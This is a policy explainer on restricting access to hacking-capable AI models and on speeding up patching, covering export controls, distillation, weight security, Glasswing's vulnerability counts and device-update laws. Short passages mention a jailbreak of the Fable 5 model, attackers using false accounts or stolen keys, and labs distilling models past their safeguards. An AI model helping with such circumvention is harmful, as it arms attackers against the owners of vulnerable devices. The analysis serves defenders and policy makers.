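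Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. Europe depended on the American GPS system and had good relations with Washington, but still spent heavily on its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny the service in a crisis. Building a frontier model is much harder for most countries, so they recommend cheaper protections, such as negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing centres, and open-weight models that a country runs itself.

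They acknowledge that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings that organisations can fix without a frontier model. The June interruption was therefore less damaging to allies' security than it sounds. The argument will be stronger if defenders come to rely on these models to find and fix flaws as fast as attackers can exploit them.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes the related criticism that an order meant to stop attackers hurt defenders. The order did prevent attackers from reaching Fable 5 through false accounts while it was off. But if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, a spy with an American's stolen key would have got through, because a ban based on nationality is only as reliable as the identity checks used to enforce it.

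### The other legal tools

Governments have other ways to limit access to strong models, each aimed at a different route:

| Tool | Route it is meant to block | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls | Training a model at home | In force and tightened on November 19 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Training on rented chips | Passed by the House, waiting in the Senate |
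| Penalties for distillation | Copying a model through its answers | An official accusation, but no penalty attached to it |
| Security rules for weights | Theft | Mostly voluntary commitments |
| Limits on open release | Downloading | Existing export rules exempt widely published software |

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best evidence that these controls work is that Chinese developers are short of computing power, but that shortage is also one reason they turned to distillation.

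Restricted chips still get past export controls. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed was involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market for chips is growing faster than regulators' ability to contain it.

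#### The November rule

Chinese companies have also been able to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), citing cyber-espionage as one reason. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

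The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "a large amount" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

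A frontier model takes far more than that to train, but far less to run. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. Even allowing for the extra memory the model needs while running, a customer could run more than ten copies without reaching the threshold. The rule may therefore slow the development of China's next model but do little to stop a hacking unit from using the current one.

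#### What Congress may add

Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make smuggled chips easier to find by requiring exported chips to have a security feature that shows whether they have gone somewhere they shouldn't. One method is to send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A later reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a slow network could also cause the delay.

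The department could choose periodic inspections instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman also objects that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, longer than open-weight models currently take to catch up.

In July, US lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for such measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support makes them more likely to pass, because Congress almost always passes the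 defence bill.

However, the department has suspended a separate rule that would tighten controls by extending existing restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The suspension lasts until January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, a blacklisted company may still be able to buy through an affiliate.

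### Renting access

The November rule controls where chips go, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate remote use directly, including use through cloud services. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee.

FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supports the bill because foreign adversaries can currently rent the chips they aren't allowed to buy. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a cloud company would still have to find out who its customers are. An intelligence service could rent through a company in another country, much as it could buy a stolen API key.

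The bill would also strengthen the government's position if a dispute like the one in June arose again. If the law treated a model as a controlled product, the department could regulate remote access to it without calling each answer an export. It would remain unclear whether a model is such a product.

### Penalties for copying

Developers already forbid customers from using their models to train competing models, but a contract is hard to enforce against someone who used a false name. In a public advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Such an advisory can help developers recognise a campaign, but it doesn't punish anyone.

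A law could let the government fine such companies or stop Americans from doing business with them. Sanctions would probably hurt a company that wants foreign customers and investors, but they would matter much less to a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad. The government would also usually impose them after the copying had happened, and if the company had already published the weights of its new model, sanctions couldn't reverse that.

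Sanctions on access to the models themselves may face a legal obstacle. The Harvard essay notes that the main American sanctions law doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. This exemption protects the exchange of ideas with people in sanctioned countries, and Congress could struggle to remove attack code from it without also removing legitimate research.

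Technical measures have better evidence behind them than penalties do. Zhipu's researchers gave up on Fable when its safeguards spoiled their training data, but they switched to another company's model. Legally requiring every developer to meet a minimum standard for safeguards might therefore protect more than fining companies that get around them.

### Guarding the weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed the entry for weights.

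The entry would have stopped a company from sending weights abroad without a licence, but thieves would ignore it. Preventing theft takes a different rule that requires developers to protect weights against a stated level of attacker. RAND's five security levels could provide the standard. There is no direct evidence of how well such a requirement would work.

Requiring disclosure is easier. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. Anthropic has promised to work with the government and other companies on a common voluntary standard. A developer that spends heavily on security can currently fall behind one that spends the money on training, and a binding minimum would reduce that disadvantage.

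### Open weights

A limit on publishing weights would address the easiest way for a state without its own developer to get a model. The main argument for such a limit is that nobody can recall a published model, even if testers find a year later that it can build phone exploits. The developer of a closed model can ban an attacker or add a filter, as Anthropic did in June.

The argument against limiting open models is that defenders need them too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending private code to a foreign company, and a researcher who doesn't qualify for verified access can use one to look for flaws. Poorer countries that could never afford to train a model can adapt a free one to their needs. A downloaded model would also have kept working when Fable 5 became unavailable. CEPA writes that "no country can suddenly announce a ban" on an open model.

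An American limit would also not cover the strongest open-weight models for hacking, which come from China. It could slow American developers while their Chinese rivals kept publishing, and foreign defenders would then depend more on China. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge spread through research papers and free software. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

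Frontier models differ from encryption because a few programmers could write strong encryption from a published description, while building a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Regulators would therefore have only a small number of developers to watch. China could also restrict its own models. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could do this with a few additions to its 2023 AI rules. Woodward and Rogoyski think it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that rely on these models could then keep the versions they had but might get no new ones.

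The most defensible limit would be a narrow one that required developers to test a model's hacking abilities before publishing its weights, and let them publish if the model added little to what was already free to download. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, which shows that such tests are possible in the time available. But a developer might still publish after bad results, and no American law could stop Moonshot from doing so.

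### Amodei's proposals

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States fell back on export controls because it has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) adds that officials lack milder remedies and a standard way to test models. With such remedies, for example, they might have ordered Anthropic in June to block one kind of request, or to limit Fable 5 to existing customers while it built a filter.

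Days before the order arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a law that would let the government block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to stop risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

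The outside tests matter most for limiting access to hacking abilities. Independent testers could have examined Amazon's jailbreak against agreed criteria, instead of leaving officials and the company to argue over it by phone. The power to stop training would also cover unreleased models, which a spy could steal. The waiting period would do less to prevent attackers from gaining access, though it could give defenders more time with each new model.

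According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern is reasonable, because a large developer can afford assessors and lawyers more easily than a small one. Lawmakers could reduce it by applying the rules only to models above a high level of ability and by barring companies from choosing their own testers. But without a law, the problem exposed in June remains, because officials can still shut down a model overnight under rules that no company had a chance to read in advance.

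### Talks with China

None of these American rules can bind a Chinese intelligence agency, so some people propose an agreement between the two governments. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes official talks that had largely stalled by spring 2026 and mostly concerned chips. Chinese participants in unofficial meetings were more interested in American chip restrictions and the regulation of existing products than in the dangers of future models. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that chips were still contentious in Washington when Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September.

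China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States give China tightly controlled access to a Mythos-level model in exchange for restraint. Both countries would try to keep the most dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists. China has something to gain because its people and companies use much of the same software as everyone else and benefit when someone fixes its flaws.

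An agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals seems more achievable than one to stop spying, because both governments spy and neither is likely to give it up. It would also be easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, but neither government can see what the other's hackers run on their own computers.

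## Fixing devices before attackers reach them

Restrictions on strong models mainly delay attackers, perhaps by six or seven months, until open-weight models catch up. To fix devices in that time, someone has to find each flaw, check that it's real, write a patch, test it and send it out, and then every owner has to install it.

### Where AI saves time

AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other step in fixing them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that after one month the project's partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

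AI can also help write patches. In a message quoted by Walton (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, wrote that maintainers, the people who look after such software, were already using language models to develop fixes. Later steps depend more on people and on other companies:

| Step | What AI can do | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
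| Find the flaw | Most of the work, given the source code | Reverse engineering when there is no source code |
| Check the report | Reproduce crashes, spot duplicates | Judging whether the flaw matters in practice |
| Write the patch | Draft a fix | Review by someone who knows the program |
| Test it | Write and run tests | Trying it on every supported device |
| Send it out | Little | Chip makers, manufacturers and carriers act in turn |
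| Install it | Almost nothing | Waiting for the owner |

Suppose it takes 30 days to find a flaw, 14 to write the patch, 14 to test it and send it out, and 60 for the average owner to install it, for a total of 118 days. If AI cuts the first step to one day, the total is still 89. An attacker needs only to find the flaw and build an exploit, so AI speeds up nearly all of the attacker's work.

### What Glasswing has fixed

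Besides giving partners access to its models, Anthropic uses them to scan open-source software, and it publishes the results. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
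| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and the company has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Maintainers are also short of time. By May, some had asked the company to slow down, and serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. That broader count grew by 208 in two months, from 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It may slightly overstate Anthropic's contribution,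 because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched if a fix appeared after the report, which could include fixes that someone else prompted. The list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 over the same period.

Many of the reports also turn out to be wrong or minor. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge number of devices, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. They rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Anthropic says 94.2% of the flaws are real, but that figure covers only the reports that outside firms reviewed. Claude also exaggerates how serious flaws are. Garrity found that it rated 91.5% of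 one set as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Checking reports before sending them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning project that verifies every finding first, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws Glasswing reported, though many of its reports are recent.

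VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes this as a sign that the danger was oversold, but flaws that defenders find and fix first should go unexploited. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic normally waits 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing details, because releasing them sooner would help attackers.

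These counts exclude what partners such as Apple and Google fixed in their own products, so they don't measure how much safer phones have become. Companies may well be faster than volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, which Anthropic attributes largely to their working on their own code. Companies can also do some of the volunteers' work. Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 open-source flaws by early October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

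### The government clearinghouse

So many flaws are reported that someone has to decide which to fix first. The June 2026 executive order created a voluntary clearinghouse for this, led by the Treasury. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, its job is to coordinate who scans what, confirm flaws, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It can't order companies to fix flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't said how it would protect sensitive data, and a central list of unpatched flaws would be an excellent target for a spy agency. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own hacking, which could make companies hesitate to report flaws to a government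 programme. Gold Eagle's success depends on companies trusting it, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. It could also reduce duplicated work. Anthropic's ledger already marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and the duplication will grow as more companies scan the same code. But *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes rival state and private schemes starting up alongside Gold Eagle, so a company may have to choose between them or report the same flaw several times.

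### Proving that a flaw can't exist

A mathematical proof can show that a program has no bugs of a particular kind, which finding and fixing bugs one at a time cannot do. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that many programs share). Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem. In some cases, Claude had to patch bugs it found before it could complete the proof.

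The proof starts with a precise statement, for example that a function never writes outside its own piece of memory. The model then writes logical steps that derive that statement from the code, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. Testing can't give the same assurance, because an input of only 100 bytes has 256¹⁰⁰ possible values, more than 10²⁴⁰, and no computer could try them all.

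Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. If models greatly reduce that work, manufacturers could remove whole types of flaws before a device goes on sale.

However, a proof covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error as long as they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. A program could meet that standard and still accept the wrong password at login. A proven library also protects a device only after the manufacturer has built it in and the owner has installed the update.

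### Getting the patch onto the device

Google's security bulletin for November 2026 listed 216 Android flaws, 23 of them critical, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw* (2026). The December 2025 bulletin listed 107. Monthly totals vary a lot, so this comparison alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase, but other companies have had larger patch releases too. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

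One of the Android flaws might let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner doing anything. As of November 4, Google knew of no attacks using the flaw, and it rated the flaw critical on the assumption that the phone's other protections have failed. Google can't send this fix through its Play system, so owners have to wait for their manufacturer or mobile carrier to send it.

Some devices will never get a fix. A researcher who publishes as Mark B found a bug that lets a single text message crash a phone's calling software. The researcher says phones running Android 12 and 13 contain the same code but don't get the fix that newer versions do.

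AI can't easily fix home devices whose manufacturers have stopped updating them or gone out of business. Even if a model reconstructed an old router's software and wrote a good patch, many routers would reject it without the manufacturer's digital signature. If the manufacturer no longer exists, there may be nobody left who can sign the patch.

### Pressure from WhatsApp

When owners ignore a patch, another company may be able to push them to install it. WhatsApp announced on November 30 that it would log people out if it detected signs that their iPhone was compromised, and let them back in only after they had updated iOS. The Hacker News reports that over the following weeks WhatsApp will require everyone on a vulnerable version to update, whether or not there are signs of an attack. New accounts will also need a secure version. Telegram is only sending warnings to users of older versions.

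This could work better than a reminder from Apple, because many people would rather install an update than lose their messages. It may reach people who have never heard of DarkSword. But someone whose iPhone is too old for the fix would have to buy another phone or give up WhatsApp. Criminals could also imitate the warnings, much as the suspected Russian group GTG-20006 used fake prompts to get hotel guests to install malware.

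Internet providers often supply their customers' routers and can update them remotely. They are the nearest thing routers have to WhatsApp, an app that people need every day and that can block outdated devices.

### What the law requires

Few owners choose a camera for its update policy, so manufacturers have little commercial reason to support old products. Three governments have begun to regulate them:

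| Rule | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Fast reports of exploited flaws; security updates, normally for at least five years | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
| UK product security law | No shared default passwords; a published support period; a contact for reporting flaws | In force since April 29, 2024 |
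| US router rule | No approval of new foreign-made consumer models without an exemption | In force since March 2026 |

The European law goes furthest. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The update requirement generally doesn't apply to products that reach the market before December 2027, so it won't help with the devices already in people's homes. Cars fall under separate rules.

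While the EU was drafting the law, security researchers objected that these early reports would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws. China's reporting rule raises the same concern, although the EU's covers only flaws that attackers already use.

Britain's ban on shared passwords addresses the weakness that let Mirai spread. But the law sets no minimum support period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short one.

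The American rule restricts routers based on where they come from, which matters if a government could make the manufacturer misuse its access. It does less about routers that are no longer kept up to date. Most of the routers the FBI cleaned in the KV-botnet case were from American brands, Cisco and Netgear, and no longer received updates. The rule lets people keep using routers they already own, and they may keep old ones longer if new models become scarce or expensive. The Federal Communications Commission, which issued the rule, also had to grant a temporary waiver so that manufacturers could keep updating models it had already approved.

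### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Attackers can choose their target and need only one way in. They can try a hundred exploits and ignore the 99 that fail, while a manufacturer that ships one faulty patch may break its customers' devices.

Manufacturers have the source code and know what it is meant to do. They can run a model on new code before releasing it, and one patch can protect every device that installs it. Anthropic expects these advantages to eventually make software far safer, but warns of an "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

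Patching is more effective if models can find only a limited number of flaws in a product, because defenders can then remove most of them. If the supply is practically endless, each patch barely affects an attacker's chances. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are some evidence that the supply is limited, since they suggest that separate searches keep finding the same flaws, though some may be repeated entries. Such overlap also makes delays in patching dangerous, because an attacker with a similar model would probably find the flaws that are still unpatched.

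A rough calculation shows why the answer may differ between devices. Suppose the device's updates have fixed a share d of the flaws that models can find, and an attacker independently finds k flaws in each of L layers of defence. The attacker needs at least one unpatched flaw in every layer, and the chance of having one is

(1 − dᵏ)ᴸ.

Patching protects a device much more when an attacker has to get through several layers of defense. In an invented example, an attacker finds 20 flaws in a device, and there is a 90% chance that an update has already fixed each one. If the device is a router with one layer, the attacker has an 88% chance of getting in. If it is a phone with five layers and four of the flaws are in each layer, the chance is about 0.5%. If the phone's owner skips updates and the chance that each flaw has been fixed drops to 50%, the attacker's chance rises to 72%. The example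 assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but real flaws vary.

AI may therefore favour defenders on a new phone that installs updates promptly, at least against attackers whose models are no better than the manufacturer's. On an old router that gets no updates, AI mainly helps the attacker, because nobody will use it to fix the router's flaws. The owner can still replace the router, and the internet provider can block the traffic an attack relies on, as Sprint did for the Jeeps.
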